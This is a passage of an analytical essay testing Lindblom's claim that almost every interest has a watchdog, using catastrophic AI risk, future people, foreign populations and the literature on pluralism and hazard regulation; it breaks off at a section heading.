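# Does every important interest have a watchdog? Lindblom's claim about mutual adjustment, tested on catastrophic AI risk, future people and foreign populations

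## What Lindblom claimed and what would test it

Charles Lindblom (1917–2018), an American economist and political scientist at Yale University, spent much of his career studying how governments reach tolerable decisions about problems too complicated for anyone to understand fully. *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (Lindblom, 1959) defended American officials' untidy approach of making small changes with narrow aims against colleagues who wanted to plan policy from a complete view of society's goals. The editors of Public Administration Review, which published the article, called it the most cited, reprinted and downloaded in the journal's history when they introduced a reassessment of it in 2015. That reassessment, Bendor's *Incrementalism*, found that later research had strengthened Lindblom's case against comprehensive planning, but that the record of the method he recommended instead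 was more mixed.

In his 1959 article, Lindblom described policy as the result of many groups and agencies interacting, each with its own aims and none in charge of the whole. They adapt to one another, bargain or get in one another's way, a process he later named partisan mutual adjustment. Each neglects most of what matters to the others. Lindblom claimed that this neglect does less damage than one would expect because nearly every interest has a watchdog, meaning some group or agency that protects it. The idea belongs to pluralism, the view that many competing groups share power in a democracy and none of them dominates.

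Farmers, unions and school boards fit this picture well, but other interests fit it less obviously. Future people cannot join an organisation. People in one country are affected by decisions that governments and companies make in another, where they have no vote. Nearly everyone has a stake in reducing catastrophic AI risk, the chance that advanced AI causes deaths or loss of human control on a scale that later policy could not repair. But at least while the danger looks remote, this is a diffuse interest, meaning that many people share it and each has too little at stake to organise for it.

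### Leaving things out on purpose

Lindblom opened the article with an official who has to make policy on inflation. Under the textbook procedure, which he called the root method, the official lists every relevant value (full employment, reasonable profits, the safety of small savings, avoiding a stock market crash) and works out how much of each is worth giving up for the others. The official then compares every possible policy, including abolishing markets. Nobody can do this. Under the alternative, the branch method, the official chooses one fairly simple aim, such as level prices, lets a few other aims qualify it, and disregards most other social values as beyond the immediate task. This approach later became known as incrementalism, which means making policy by small changes to what exists, with repeated correction.

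Lindblom gave two reasons for keeping policy changes small. The first was that democracies already changed policy in small steps. Both American parties, for example, favoured unemployment compensation and differed over the level of benefits, so an analyst who studied radical alternatives was studying policies that would not be adopted. The second was that small changes make the most of limited knowledge, because people can roughly foresee the consequences of a policy that resembles the last one.

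The branch method's second simplification is harder to defend. The analyst also ignores important consequences of the policies under study, along with the values those consequences affect. Lindblom conceded that this looks shocking.

### The watchdog passage

Lindblom's first defence was that officials who attempt a comprehensive study also omit a great deal, and do so by accident, because the task exceeds human capacity. He then supposed, in his 1959 article, that each value one agency neglects is a major concern of at least one other agency. Every value would then get attention without any official having to consider them all. In such a system, he wrote, "every important interest or value has its watchdog".

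So far this is a thought experiment whose conclusion is true by construction. Lindblom then made the factual claim that American politics approximates this hypothetical system, so that "almost every interest has its watchdog." His reasons were that people in the United States are free to organize around almost any interest they share, and that government agencies are sensitive to pressure from the groups they form.

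Lindblom's evidence was the example of income distribution in the United States. No part of the government took a comprehensive view of it, but a policy still emerged from the dealings of farm groups, labour unions, municipalities, school boards, tax authorities and agencies for housing, health, highways and other matters. An income problem that one of them ignored became central for another. The example is plausible, but most of these participants are organised parties with a budget or a membership to defend. Lindblom did not count interests or look for one that nobody defended.

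Lindblom gave every important interest a watchdog only in a thought experiment. As fact, he claimed only that almost every interest has one, which leaves open whether the exceptions are trivial or grave. He expressly declined to claim that every watchdog is powerful enough. He concluded that the American arrangement can often secure a wider regard for society's values than any attempt by one group to comprehend them all. A single neglected interest therefore does not refute him, because a critic would also have to show that a central planner would have neglected it less.

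Lindblom added that watchdogs can either redress damage that other agencies have done or anticipate an injury and prevent it. When policies change only in small steps from known ones, a group can more easily guess what the others will do next and correct an injury that has already happened.

Lindblom acknowledged that one agency may destroy a value before another can defend it, or despite the other's efforts. He answered that important values can be lost under any form of organisation, including one whose planners try to take in more than people can. This is a fair reply to advocates of planning, but the people who held the value have still lost it.

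### The fuller version of 1961

Lindblom (1961) developed the argument further in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*. He was addressing economists who thought the federal budget process irrational because Congress had no formal procedure for matching revenue to spending and nobody set out the nation's objectives before choosing among programmes. He answered that such critics often commit a fallacy of composition. They see that each decision-maker ignores important things and infer that the process as a whole ignores them.

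In Lindblom's worked example, the President and some advisers agree on a large increase in highway spending to strengthen national defence, reduce congestion and develop the economy. They do not consider how evenly the federal money is distributed among the fifty states. They also ignore road deaths, car design, the profits of existing toll roads, the homes and recreational land the roads will destroy, sales of home furnishings, family life and churchgoing.

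Different groups defend the neglected interests at different times and in different places. Representatives of the states and the toll-road authorities speak up when the plan reaches Congress, if not sooner. They may settle quickly, because they need to agree only on changes to the programme, not on the President's reasons or one another's. Other groups wait until Congress is well into its deliberations, and still others work on the officials who will carry out the programme. The churchmen act last, when they notice years later that too many people are driving on Sundays instead of attending services, and look for ways to counter this. They may never connect the problem with the highway programme, but on Lindblom's account they don't need to, because they can deal with it where they encounter it.

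Lindblom wrote that sometimes no one will act to protect a neglected value until a decade later, when the danger to it has become clear. He counted this in the system's favour because it shows that an interest neglected in the original decision can still be addressed later. He meant the example to show only that many narrow decisions can add up to a rational policy. He didn't consider unequal attention to values an objection, because planners also give them unequal attention.

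The churchmen can wait out their decade because churches are still standing and Sunday comes round every week. Road deaths, which are on the same list, are a harder case. A later campaign can't help the people who have already died, but it can help next year's drivers through safer cars or slower roads. People still have an interest in staying alive on the road after those deaths, so that interest can acquire a watchdog later. Lindblom did not draw this distinction, but repair in his sense seems to require that the interest outlast the injury.

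The 1961 paper also distinguishes at least three forms of partisan mutual adjustment, and a group often engages in all of them at once.

In atomistic adjustment, a group makes decisions without considering their effect on others. For example, highway planners ignore wildlife conservationists, who must then rearrange their plans around the new road. Lindblom took the idea from economists' model of perfect competition.

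In deferential adjustment, a group avoids policies that would hurt another group. It does this partly out of custom, as when people leave a colleague's private choices alone, and partly out of fear of countermoves. Some congressmen will drop an objective if it turns out to challenge the President's programme.

In strategic adjustment, groups manipulate each other. They argue, often by appealing to values that only the other side holds. They bargain with threats and promises, as when the Army Engineers and the Reclamation Bureau exchanged promises to produce the Pick-Sloan plan for the Missouri River. They also injure or obstruct each other directly, sometimes without the other group learning who was responsible. A group with no influence over its target can form an alliance with one that has some.

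How well an interest is protected depends on which of these forms of adjustment it can count on. Atomistic adjustment leaves the injured party to cope after the harm is done. Deference prevents harm, but mostly to those who can retaliate or whose territory others already respect. Strategy requires a voice and something to trade, or an ally who has both. A group with none of these advantages has only the protection that others choose to give it.

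Lindblom then offered a set of what he called hypotheses. The first, which is the broadest statement of the watchdog claim in either text, is that partisan mutual adjustment can give influence to "any value held to be important by any group of people". He thought it did not matter that most interests take no part in most decisions, so long as each is influential somewhere. The word "can" leaves open how often this happens. The word "held" limits protection to values that people already care about, so an interest that nobody has noticed yet, or whose owners do not exist yet, has no protection until a living person takes it up.

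Lindblom's second hypothesis was that policy gives more weight to values that many people share or that some feel intensely. He thought even a small active minority could produce a fair result if its mix of values roughly matched that of the larger body of citizens who care about policy but take no part. Abram Bergson, a Harvard economist whose comment appears in the same volume, had doubts about the whole division of labour. He thought an official who leaves something out, trusting the wider process to weigh it properly, might often be disappointed.

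### What would count against the claim

Lindblom argued in the 1961 paper that in many circumstances a policy needs no other test than that it came out of mutual adjustment, provided that the adjustment meets certain conditions. He left specifying those conditions to future research and compared the gap to the trouble economists have in defining workable competition.

The five conditions and their labels are a reconstruction from remarks scattered through the two texts. Lindblom never drew up such a list himself.

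1. Presence. Some group or agency treats the interest as a major concern. The 1959 argument starts by supposing this, and the freedom to combine is the reason for thinking it true.
2. Loyalty. The watchdog serves the interest it claims to serve. Lindblom mostly took this for granted, but his active minority yields a fair result only if it resembles the people it stands in for.
3. Access. Somebody with the power to decide hears the watchdog. In 1959 this is the sensitivity of agencies to pressure. In the highway story it is the choice between the White House, Congress and the officials who run the programme.
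4. Influence. The watchdog can change the outcome. Here Lindblom was cautious from the start, and from the late 1970s he rejected the idea that a counter-group generally forms to restore the balance, as Hans Blokland recounts in Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think*.
5. Timing. The watchdog learns of the danger and acts before the harm is beyond repair. This answers the admission that one agency may destroy a value before another can be roused.

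Counting the groups in a debate does not settle whether any of them is watching for a particular danger. Rowen (1966), in *Bargaining and Analysis in Government*, recalled two American defence debates, one over bombers and another, several years later, over strategic missiles. Both times the parties argued about how many each side had, and largely did not debate what the numbers meant for the vulnerability of the forces, which Rowen considered the main issue. The example supports the point even though Rowen was not a neutral witness. He was assistant director of the Bureau of the Budget, which was then spreading systematic analysis through the federal departments as a remedy for this kind of failure.

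A failure on one of the five conditions also has to be matched to the part of the claim it tests. Because Lindblom allowed for exceptions, an interest with no watchdog counts against "almost every interest" only if the gap is large or covers a whole class of people. A weak or late watchdog is consistent with the 1959 sentence, but it counts against the 1961 hypothesis if the interest turns out to be influential nowhere. Neither finding shows that a central planner would do better. Showing that requires comparing central planning and mutual adjustment on the same kind of problem, as Lindblom asked for in 1961, hoping to learn when each is superior.

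### Harm that nobody can undo

Much of Lindblom's confidence depends on harm being repairable. His churchmen respond late, but the outcome is still tolerable because they can recover from the delay. If the harm is permanent, the only protection left is a watchdog that foresees the injury and prevents it.

A little arithmetic gives a sense of how much can go. Let *p* be the chance that watchdogs head off a harm, and *r* the chance that they repair it if they have failed to head it off. The interest comes through with probability

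*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*.

Suppose, for illustration, that prevention works three times in ten and that repair works nine times in ten when prevention fails. Harm is then prevented or repaired 93 per cent of the time, and an observer would reasonably call the interest well guarded. If repair is impossible (*r* = 0), the figure drops to 30 per cent, even though the same watchdogs are working just as hard. A good record on reversible harms is therefore poor evidence about irreversible ones, since it may mostly reflect repair.

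The more irreversible dangers a watchdog faces, the more likely it is to miss at least one. If it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping each danger, its chance of stopping all of twenty independent dangers is about 36 per cent.

The case for relying on foresight is also weaker here than the 1959 article might suggest. Lindblom thought groups could anticipate injuries because policy moves in small steps from what people already know. He wrote that proposals that depart further from existing policy typically have unpredictable consequences. A technology without close precedent may well be such a departure, even if the laws that touch it change gradually. Small steps don't guarantee foresight either. If the damage shows only after a decade, as with the Sunday drivers, a government can spend ten years moving towards a permanent loss before anyone objects to the first step.

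Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, and their staff are the first people in a position to examine each new model. How soon an outside watchdog can act therefore depends heavily on what the company looks for and whom it tells.

Lindblom's point that any organisation can lose important values applies to permanent losses too. He thought partisanship was an asset because people with narrow, distinct points of view are likely to catch what others miss, so a central office might foresee a permanent loss no better than separate agencies would, and possibly worse. But when a loss can't be repaired, the two arrangements can only be compared on how well they prevent it, and neither of his texts offers evidence on that.

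### People who cannot combine

Lindblom's 1959 argument relies on people's freedom to combine, which people not yet born do not have. Gerhard Colm of the National Planning Association, commenting in the 1961 volume, asked how unborn individuals can express their preferences about programmes whose effects will spill over on to them. He was responding to a theory of public finance built on such spillovers, but his question also applies to Lindblom's theory. Future people will adjust in the atomistic sense, by living with the results. They cannot bargain or obstruct, and nobody has to fear their countermoves. In another of his 1961 hypotheses, Lindblom pictured democratic societies securing each group's consent by conceding whatever it requires in return, but future people cannot give or withhold consent.

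Many people in other countries are free to combine into groups, and they do, but the agencies Lindblom described respond to groups inside the United States, so a foreign group starts with poor access to them. Its own government may bargain for it. Lindblom remarked in passing that mutual adjustment can and does lead to violence under some rules, and he gave relations between nations as his example.

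People who cannot take part in the process depend on a proxy to speak for them, such as a campaigning group, an official with a statutory duty or a sympathetic legislator. Lindblom's theory allows for deliberate help of this kind. According to Blokland in Social Science Works, Lindblom held that politics can and must regulate the market in which groups negotiate over policy. For example, if talks about the future of livestock farming leave animals and the natural environment with too little protection, the government is responsible for strengthening the groups that represent them adequately. Because a central decision can create or strengthen a watchdog, planning and mutual adjustment are less sharply opposed than they appeared in 1959.

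The loyalty condition matters especially for proxies. Lindblom expected would-be group leaders to compete for followers, which would push each of them to voice the group's preferences better than their rivals did. That works for a union, whose members can desert a leader who misreads them. A proxy for future people competes for donors, voters or ministers who are alive now, and these may reward whatever account of the future they already like. People born in 2150 can't switch to a rival organisation, so only other living people can check such a proxy, by examining what it does.

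## Theoretical objections and Lindblom's replies

Lindblom's critics mostly accepted his claim that no official can fully understand a complicated problem, but they doubted that groups looking after their own interests would together look after nearly everyone's. Lindblom came to share several of their doubts. *Assessing incrementalism*, a later review, notes that his theory has no single classic source and no fully consistent version, so his 1979 replies do not always defend what he wrote in 1959.

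### Whether a threatened group will organise

In 1959 Lindblom expected interests to have watchdogs because Americans were free to form groups. The political scientist David Truman had already given the fullest account of how that might happen in *The Governmental Process* (1951). He treated any interest that people share as a potential group. When something disrupts their usual way of life, the people affected interact more and may form an organisation. Truman thought potential groups could have influence even before they organised, because politicians who expect trouble from them will avoid provoking it.

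The economist Mancur Olson denied that people organise simply because they would all gain by it. His book *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) deals with benefits that reach everyone in a group, including those who did nothing to obtain them. The defeat of a harmful rule is such a benefit. A self-interested member will pay towards it only if

Δ*q* × *v* > *c*,

where *v* is what success is worth to that member, *c* is the payment, and Δ*q* is how much the payment raises the chance of success. In a large group Δ*q* is usually tiny.

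Suppose a proposed rule would bring five firms $1 million each and cost a million people $10 each. The public would lose twice as much as the firms gain. Suppose also that a campaign on either side costs $200,000.

| | Five firms | A million people |
|---|---|---|
| Stake of each member | $1,000,000 | $10 |
| Stake of the whole group | $5,000,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Equal share of the campaign | $40,000 | 20 cents |
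| Share as a part of the member's stake | 4% | 2% |

Members of the public hold back because one person can achieve so little, not because of the expense. The last row shows that an equal share would take a smaller part of each person's stake than of each firm's. A single firm could pay for the whole campaign and still expect to gain if that raised the chance of getting the rule by more than 20 percentage points. A person who gives 20 cents supplies one millionth of the budget. Even if the full budget would turn certain defeat into certain victory, and each cent added equally to the chance of winning, the gift would be worth a thousandth of a cent to the giver, or one 20,000th of its cost.

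The calculation is very different for someone who cares about the other people. The same 20 cents prevents an expected $10 of losses across the whole public, so it is worth giving for anyone who values a stranger's dollar at more than a fiftieth of their own. Olson's argument therefore allows for watchdogs that depend on conscience or on a rich patron. He also explained that some large organisations exist anyway because they compel people to join or offer members something outsiders can't have, such as insurance or a professional journal. They can then use the proceeds to lobby. But members who stay for the insurance have little reason to leave when the lobbying is poor, which weakens the loyalty condition.

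Lindblom can partly answer Olson because he counts government agencies as watchdogs. Taxes pay for an agency, so the million people don't have to raise the 20 cents from one another. But someone still has to press for the agency to exist, and its staff have to resist five firms with good reason to attend every hearing. Lindblom expected watchdogs because people are free to combine. Olson's argument shows that this freedom isn't enough, but not that the watchdogs are missing.

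Lindblom offered another reply in a 2000 interview with Hans Blokland, published by Social Science Works. Most shoppers never look at the price of lettuce, he said, but perhaps 5 per cent do, and that is enough to keep shops in check. He suggested that a similarly small group of active citizens might be enough to improve a democracy, though he added that he was perhaps far too optimistic. But as Olson would have noticed, a shopper who checks prices saves money at once and protects the others by accident, whereas a citizen who spends an evening reading a draft regulation may save nothing.

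The history of American pesticides shows both patterns. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) describes how beekeepers noticed damage to their bees soon after farmers began using inorganic pesticides in the 1870s. Orchard owners paid attention because they needed the bees for pollination. Entomologists enclosed a tree and its bees in netting and sprayed it as usual, and a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s agricultural experts were advising farmers not to spray until the trees had finished blossoming. The beekeepers were few and had a great deal to lose, and the people causing the damage were also harmed by it.

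People who ate the fruit had none of these advantages. American consumers did acquire watchdogs, but they did not organize to create them. Boston's health department protected them at first. In 1919 it began seizing western apples and pears, some with more than twenty times the residue accepted in world commerce. In late 1925 and early 1926 British newspapers ran nearly a thousand cartoons, articles and editorials against American fruit contaminated with arsenic, and the British government threatened an embargo. American shippers then limited the arsenic on fruit for export. Fruit sold in the United States gradually improved too, but its residues stayed above the British limits. Morone and Woodhouse attribute this to the farm lobby's strength in Congress.

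### Getting into the argument

E. E. Schattschneider, another American political scientist, thought that the outcome of a conflict depends largely on who joins it. In *The Semisovereign People* (1960) he argued that the side winning a private quarrel wants to keep it private, while the losing side tries to bring in onlookers. Organised pressure groups, in his view, drew mostly on business and the better-off, and most people had no way into their disputes. An interest may therefore have a defender who is shut out of the decision. Lindblom's 1961 account offers an answer, since a group that fails with the President can try Congress, the officials who run the programme, or a more influential ally. This is a good answer for a group that knows a decision is coming and has the resources to pursue it from office to office, but it helps much less if the same sort of people are excluded everywhere.

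Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz looked at issues that never become disputes. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), they described a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing. A researcher who studied only the meeting's decisions would find no conflict and no exercise of power. Yet others may have power over the professor because their values and procedures keep the matter from coming up. Defenders of pluralism replied that nobody can observe a non-event, so a critic could see suppression wherever people were content. This is a real difficulty for research, but researchers can sometimes look for complaints made outside official channels, or compare the case with places where the same grievance did reach a council or a court.

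Lindblom's own theory includes something very like the professor's silence. He used the example of a congressman who drops an objective rather than challenge the President's programme to show how the process takes account of other people's interests. But for anyone who would have benefited from that objective, the congressman's deference is the kind of silence that Bachrach and Baratz described. Such deference weakens the 1961 hypothesis most when it happens at every point of access, because an interest that cannot be raised anywhere has no influence.

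### The privileged position of business

Early pluralists knew that Americans had unequal resources but worried little about it. Manley (1983) explains why in *Neo-Pluralism*, a critique of Lindblom and his Yale colleague Robert Dahl based on Marxist class analysis. The early pluralists thought that most people had some means of influence and that no single asset, such as money, gave anyone too much. If they were right, a poor watchdog might compensate with votes, expertise or public sympathy.

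Lindblom abandoned this view in the 1970s. In a new 1976 introduction to their book *Politics, Economics, and Welfare*, he and Dahl wrote that businessmen play a different kind of role from any interest group, and a much more powerful one. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), Lindblom explained why. In a market economy, companies decide what to produce, where to build, which technology to use and how many people to hire. Prices, jobs and growth depend on those decisions, and voters blame the government when they go badly. Officials can forbid a company to do something, but they can't easily order it to invest, so they have to make investment attractive. They will therefore look after many of business's needs without being lobbied.

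Companies also lobby, and Blokland notes in his introduction for Social Science Works that they have more money, knowledge and organisation than other groups. In the worked example, the five firms might save their $200,000 if they employed enough people in the right places. Their opponents could not save money this way, because an official does not lose office when a million people each lose $10.

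Lindblom's argument concerns the influence condition. It does not contradict the 1959 sentence, because even then he declined to claim that every watchdog was strong enough. It does more to undermine his 1961 suggestion that, in many circumstances, a policy needs no test beyond having emerged from mutual adjustment. If one party can threaten unemployment through ordinary business decisions, a settlement may reflect that threat more than the number of people affected or how much they care.

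A central planner in the same economy would need the same investment, and one responsible for growth might be even more anxious to get it. But a national office can be harder to intimidate than a town that stands to lose its only factory. Lindblom's argument gives no general reason to prefer either arrangement. Manley, however, thought that Dahl and Lindblom now demanded major structural reform while still relying on gradual change and defending other features of the system that produced the results they deplored. If he is right, adding new groups to the bargaining will do little about an imbalance that comes from private control of investment. Manley argued from theory and from Dahl and Lindblom's writings, and did not compare how well different arrangements protect particular interests.

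### New problems and basic choices

Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli political scientist, published the best-known early attack on small steps in *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?* (1964). He argued that Lindblom's method works only when present policies are broadly satisfactory and both the problems and the means of dealing with them stay much the same over time. If current policy is failing badly, a slightly altered version will probably fail too. If the problem or the technology is new, past experience is a poor guide to what the next step will do. Dror also worried that officials would use Lindblom's article to excuse inertia.

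These conditions matter for timing too, because Lindblom's watchdogs also relied on familiar policies to foresee injuries. Lindblom replied to Dror the same year in the two-page *Contexts for Change and Strategy* (1964), but he did not give a fuller defence until 1979.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni raised a related difficulty in *Mixed-Scanning: A "Third" Approach to Decision-Making* (1967). Many small decisions follow the direction set by an earlier large one. After the Second World War, the United States adopted the Truman Doctrine, a commitment to support governments it saw as under communist threat, and officials then made many small decisions within that framework. Someone who studied only the small decisions would conclude that policy moved in small steps, and would miss the decision that mattered most. A watchdog that waits for a specific injury will tend to miss such large decisions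 too.

Etzioni proposed that decision-makers survey the whole field in little detail, then examine closely whatever the survey brings up. They would use the broad survey to settle fundamental questions and work out the details incrementally. But somebody has to decide which questions are fundamental, and a survey in little detail may miss a small early sign of a large danger. Etzioni's proposal has attracted a great deal of discussion but very little empirical research.

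### The reply of 1979

Lindblom answered two decades of criticism in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through*, which Public Administration Review published in 1979. He began by distinguishing partisan mutual adjustment from incremental politics, which means changing policy by small steps, and from incremental analysis, which means deliberately simplifying a problem, for example by comparing only a few familiar alternatives. His critics, and to some extent Lindblom himself, had confused these with mutual adjustment. A government could have any of the three without the others, since a dictator can change policy by small steps and a bargaining legislature can occasionally make a large change.

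Dror's conditions concern small steps and the analysis behind them, so they would apply just as much to a central planner who took small steps. Olson and Schattschneider's arguments concern mutual adjustment, and faster or bolder policy would not answer them.

Lindblom replied to the charge of inertia by arguing that small steps can be taken quickly. A rapid series of small changes can alter a country more than one drastic reform every generation, and each change is easier to pass because it provokes less opposition. He blamed much of American government's slowness on the number of people who can veto a change, which makes even modest steps difficult. *Lindblom's lament*, a later essay, points to research on political institutions and in cognitive psychology that helps explain why the status quo persists. Lindblom also wanted speculative and even utopian thinking alongside incremental analysis,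 so he had moved some way towards Etzioni's wide view.

This reply works less well for dangers that build up slowly or strike without warning, because small steps can be quick only once somebody has seen a reason to take them. Wide veto powers help a watchdog stop a harmful proposal, but they also help an industry stop the protective rule that the watchdog wants.

Lindblom conceded that mutual adjustment does not represent all interests, and does not represent them in proportion to the number of people who hold them. He answered that this counts against it only if more central decision-making would represent a fuller range of interests, and do so more equally. He thought it often would not. A central authority also overlooks some interests and favours others, and a group it neglects has fewer other decision-makers to appeal to.

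The reply is a sound answer to someone who recommends central planning. A critic who finds that nobody spoke for tenants in a housing decision has not shown that a planning ministry would have considered their interests. But the reply defends only Lindblom's comparison of mutual adjustment with the alternatives. His claim that "almost every interest has its watchdog" may be false even if every alternative is worse. The reply also leaves out options between mutual adjustment and central planning. A government can leave most decisions to mutual adjustment and set up one office for tenants, and the relevant comparison is then between the same system with and without that office.

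Lindblom also made a larger exception than any of his critics' examples. He wrote that partisan mutual adjustment operates on ordinary policy questions, but that pluralism nearly disappears on "grand issues", which concern the basic structure of economic and political life, including the distribution of income and wealth and the powers of corporations. People rarely contest these issues because opinion on them is so uniform, and he thought indoctrination explained much of that uniformity.

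His only evidence in 1959 was the way American agencies and groups together produced a policy on income distribution. The two texts do not flatly contradict each other, since farm groups and school boards can go on adjusting particular incomes while nobody questions the overall pattern. But the example no longer supports the claim it was meant to illustrate. An exception for grand issues covers a whole class of important interests, so it refutes "almost every interest" as a general statement about American politics. Lindblom is left with a claim about ordinary policy and the argument that planners would often do no better.

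### Interests that people do not perceive

Even on ordinary questions, the 1961 hypothesis predicted influence only for values that some group of people "held to be important". In *Inquiry and Change* (1990) Lindblom argued that families, schools, governments and businesses impair people's ability to think about society, so what people say they want is a poor guide to what they would want after free and competent inquiry. He was especially suspicious of wide agreement on fundamental questions, because he expected people who thought freely about them to reach varied conclusions.

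He explained the idea to Blokland in the interview for Social Science Works. Elites that once relied on violence found it easier to teach people to respect hierarchy, obedience and leadership and to distrust equality. Members of the elites come to believe this message themselves, so no conspiracy is required. His example was a society that remains deeply suspicious of greater equality although, in his view, many of its members would plainly benefit from it.

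This problem arises at an earlier stage than the one Olson describes. Olson's million people know that they each stand to lose $10 but decide that it isn't worth acting. Impaired people do not know that they have anything to defend, so no potential group exists in Truman's sense and no politician has a reason to fear one. It also becomes harder to judge whether a representative is loyal, because faithfully repeating what members say may help to defeat their interests, and overruling them means claiming to know better than they do.

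Without further evidence, this argument can be used to dismiss any contented public as impaired. People may agree because they have thought about a question and found the same good answer, and an observer cannot tell from their agreement alone whether they have done so. Useful evidence could include opinions changing when people hear arguments that are new to them, or agreement that rises with the amount someone has spent on promoting it. The theory therefore gives a reason to distrust the absence of complaint, but it does not identify which interests have gone unnoticed.

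Lindblom's remedies were modest compared with his diagnosis. He wanted the law to stop companies from paying for political campaigns, political opinion, research, education and the arts, and he saw no reason to think that markets would collapse if companies also stopped advertising. He did not conclude that wiser people should take charge. Asked how his views had changed, he said that he had moved to the left, but that the thought of a convention to rewrite the American Constitution alarmed him. He considered the Constitution's shortcomings enormous, yet he expected a convention to end in catastrophe because the delegates would be as impaired as everyone else. He still held to the comparative reply, but in a much gloomier form, since he now thought that nobody was well placed to see what the others missed.

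### Trial and error with precautions

Some of Lindblom's followers accepted that his method could fail against dangerous technologies and tried to repair it. Morone and Woodhouse, who had both worked for him at Yale, dedicated *Averting Catastrophe* to him. They observed that ordinary trial and error works only when people can bear the mistakes and get clear information about them fairly soon. Several environmental hazards meet neither condition. A mistake may affect the whole globe and may be irreversible. Persuasive evidence about the pesticide DDT took some twenty-five years to accumulate, and evidence about lead and asbestos took longer. There are also more hazards than anyone can monitor, with over sixty thousand chemicals in commercial use in the United States when they wrote.

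They then studied American policy on toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA research (which splices genes from one organism into another), damage to the ozone layer, and the greenhouse effect. They expected to find that regulators had bungled. Instead they found five sensible strategies, though no case used all of them fully:

- protect against the worst consequences before they occur;
- err on the side of caution while the risk is uncertain;
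- test for the danger instead of waiting for it;
- set priorities among risks;
- prepare to learn from mistakes.

The regulation of recombinant DNA research came closest to the complete system. In the mid-1970s some scientists feared that altered bacteria might escape and cause epidemics. The National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research in the United States, prohibited six classes of experiment. It required laboratories to contain the rest, both physically and by using organisms that were very unlikely to survive outside. Researchers then tested worst cases. As the tests and experience proved reassuring, officials removed all the prohibitions and most of the containment rules. Because precaution made mistakes survivable, regulators could again learn from them. Morone and Woodhouse acknowledge that this was the easiest of the problems they studied, because scientists could contain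 the organisms and simulate the danger in a laboratory.

Nuclear regulators also assumed that mistakes were inevitable, and they required reactors that could withstand them. Learning from mistakes was harder in this field. Before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a similar fault had appeared at the Davis-Besse reactor. A report of it reached the Nuclear Regulatory Commission but apparently got lost among all the other information there. The Commission was a watchdog with legal authority, and it failed to act even though it had received the warning in time. The industry responded to the accident by founding an institute to collect and analyse reports of reactor incidents.

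In the atmospheric cases, scientists gave the warning. Nobody had suspected harm when companies began to sell the chemicals that deplete ozone, and no injured group could have noticed the damage as the beekeepers had. Researchers predicted it from theory and computer models, published their findings and drew the attention of journalists and governments. The United States then acted against fluorocarbon aerosols without direct evidence of harm. Scientists can thus act as watchdogs for people who don't yet know that their interests are threatened. Morone and Woodhouse thought the necessary international cooperation unlikely, but in 1987 governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which limits ozone-depleting chemicals.

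The repair changes Lindblom's theory more than the phrase "trial and error" suggests. Lindblom's participants could pursue narrow aims and correct one another's mistakes without knowing it. Morone and Woodhouse's regulators have to know that they are correcting mistakes, because somebody must arrange in advance for the mistakes to be small and visible. This requires a deliberate decision that binds everyone who creates the risk, though not a comprehensive plan. Bendor found a similar mixture when he later reassessed incrementalism. Lindblom's separate techniques were thriving in many applied fields, often alongside attempts to calculate the best choice, but the complete strategy had almost disappeared.

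The experience of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggests why regulators could not simply replace trial and error with calculation. In 1982 it proposed that a reactor should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a neighbour's risk of dying in an accident. About five Americans in ten thousand died in accidents each year, so the limit came to five in ten million. For 200 people living within a mile of a reactor, this allows

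200 × 0.0000005 = 0.0001

deaths a year, or one in ten thousand years. A hundred reactors that exactly met the goal would produce one such death in a century, so it would take hundreds of years of operation to find out whether they did. Engineers could estimate the chance from the failure rates of pumps, pipes and operators, but only if they had thought of every way in which an accident might start. The central analyst and the scattered watchdogs face the same problem, which is that they cannot learn the frequency of a disaster by waiting for it.

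Morone and Woodhouse concluded that the United States had avoided catastrophe, but they examined only a selected set of risks. They left out military technology and looked at threats that might kill thousands of people a year. They also allowed that luck, or harm that had not yet appeared, might explain part of the record. The cancer rates they reported include a dramatic rise in mesothelioma, which asbestos causes. This rise shows how much damage a long delay can allow, even in a country that avoids a general cancer epidemic.

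The system also failed to protect people against hazards that nobody had thought to include. American law made no special provision for toxic waste before the 1970s. Indoor radon, a radioactive gas, exposed people in average homes to a greater cancer risk than most dangerous chemicals did, but was still unregulated in 1986. In the worst example, a 1984 leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least two thousand people and injured nearly two hundred thousand. The cooling unit was off, the equipment meant to burn escaping gas was out of service, and the spare tank that should have been empty was full. Morone and Woodhouse wrote that it should hardly have taken a catastrophe to reveal such a vast category of hazard.

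Even risks that had a watchdog received very uneven protection. Morone and Woodhouse reproduce one set of estimates that puts the cost of saving a life at $140,000 through highway safety programmes, $300 million through workplace limits on benzene and $3 billion through one type of reactor safety equipment. Other studies gave different figures, but the range is enormous, partly because each agency spent money on its own risk without having to justify the expense against another's. Lindblom had replied in 1961 that planners also give values unequal attention. Morone and Woodhouse nevertheless wanted Congress to authorise all safety spending through one procedure, which would put the competing claims side by side without trying to calculate a perfect answer.

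David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why the precautions have to come early. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he observed that a technology is easiest to change when it is new, which is also when people know least about its effects. By the time the harm is plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He and Woodhouse later combined their ideas in a paper. *Incrementalism, Intelligent Trial-and-Error, and the Future of Political Decision Theory* (1993) recommends taking precautions at the start, keeping commitments flexible enough to reverse, and actively looking for evidence of error. For instance, a small plant that takes a year to build is easier to reconsider than a huge one that takes ten.

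These measures widen the range of dangers that mutual adjustment can handle, and they answer much of Dror's objection about timing. They do less about the other conditions. A company that must pay for the precautions has the same advantages over the public as the five firms in Olson's problem, and officials who depend on its investment have the same reasons to accommodate it. Morone and Woodhouse counted the vigilance of activists, scientists and officials, and sometimes even their overreaction, as part of how the system works, so they did not want these people to take their findings as permission to relax.

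## Counts of organised groups and studies of policy outcomes

Since Lindblom made his claim, other political scientists have come close to counting watchdogs, which he did not do. Some listed the organisations that work on national policy in Washington and asked who pays for them. Others compared what groups and citizens wanted with what the government then did. Almost all of this research covers the United States, which suits a claim Lindblom made about American politics.

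### Who has an organisation

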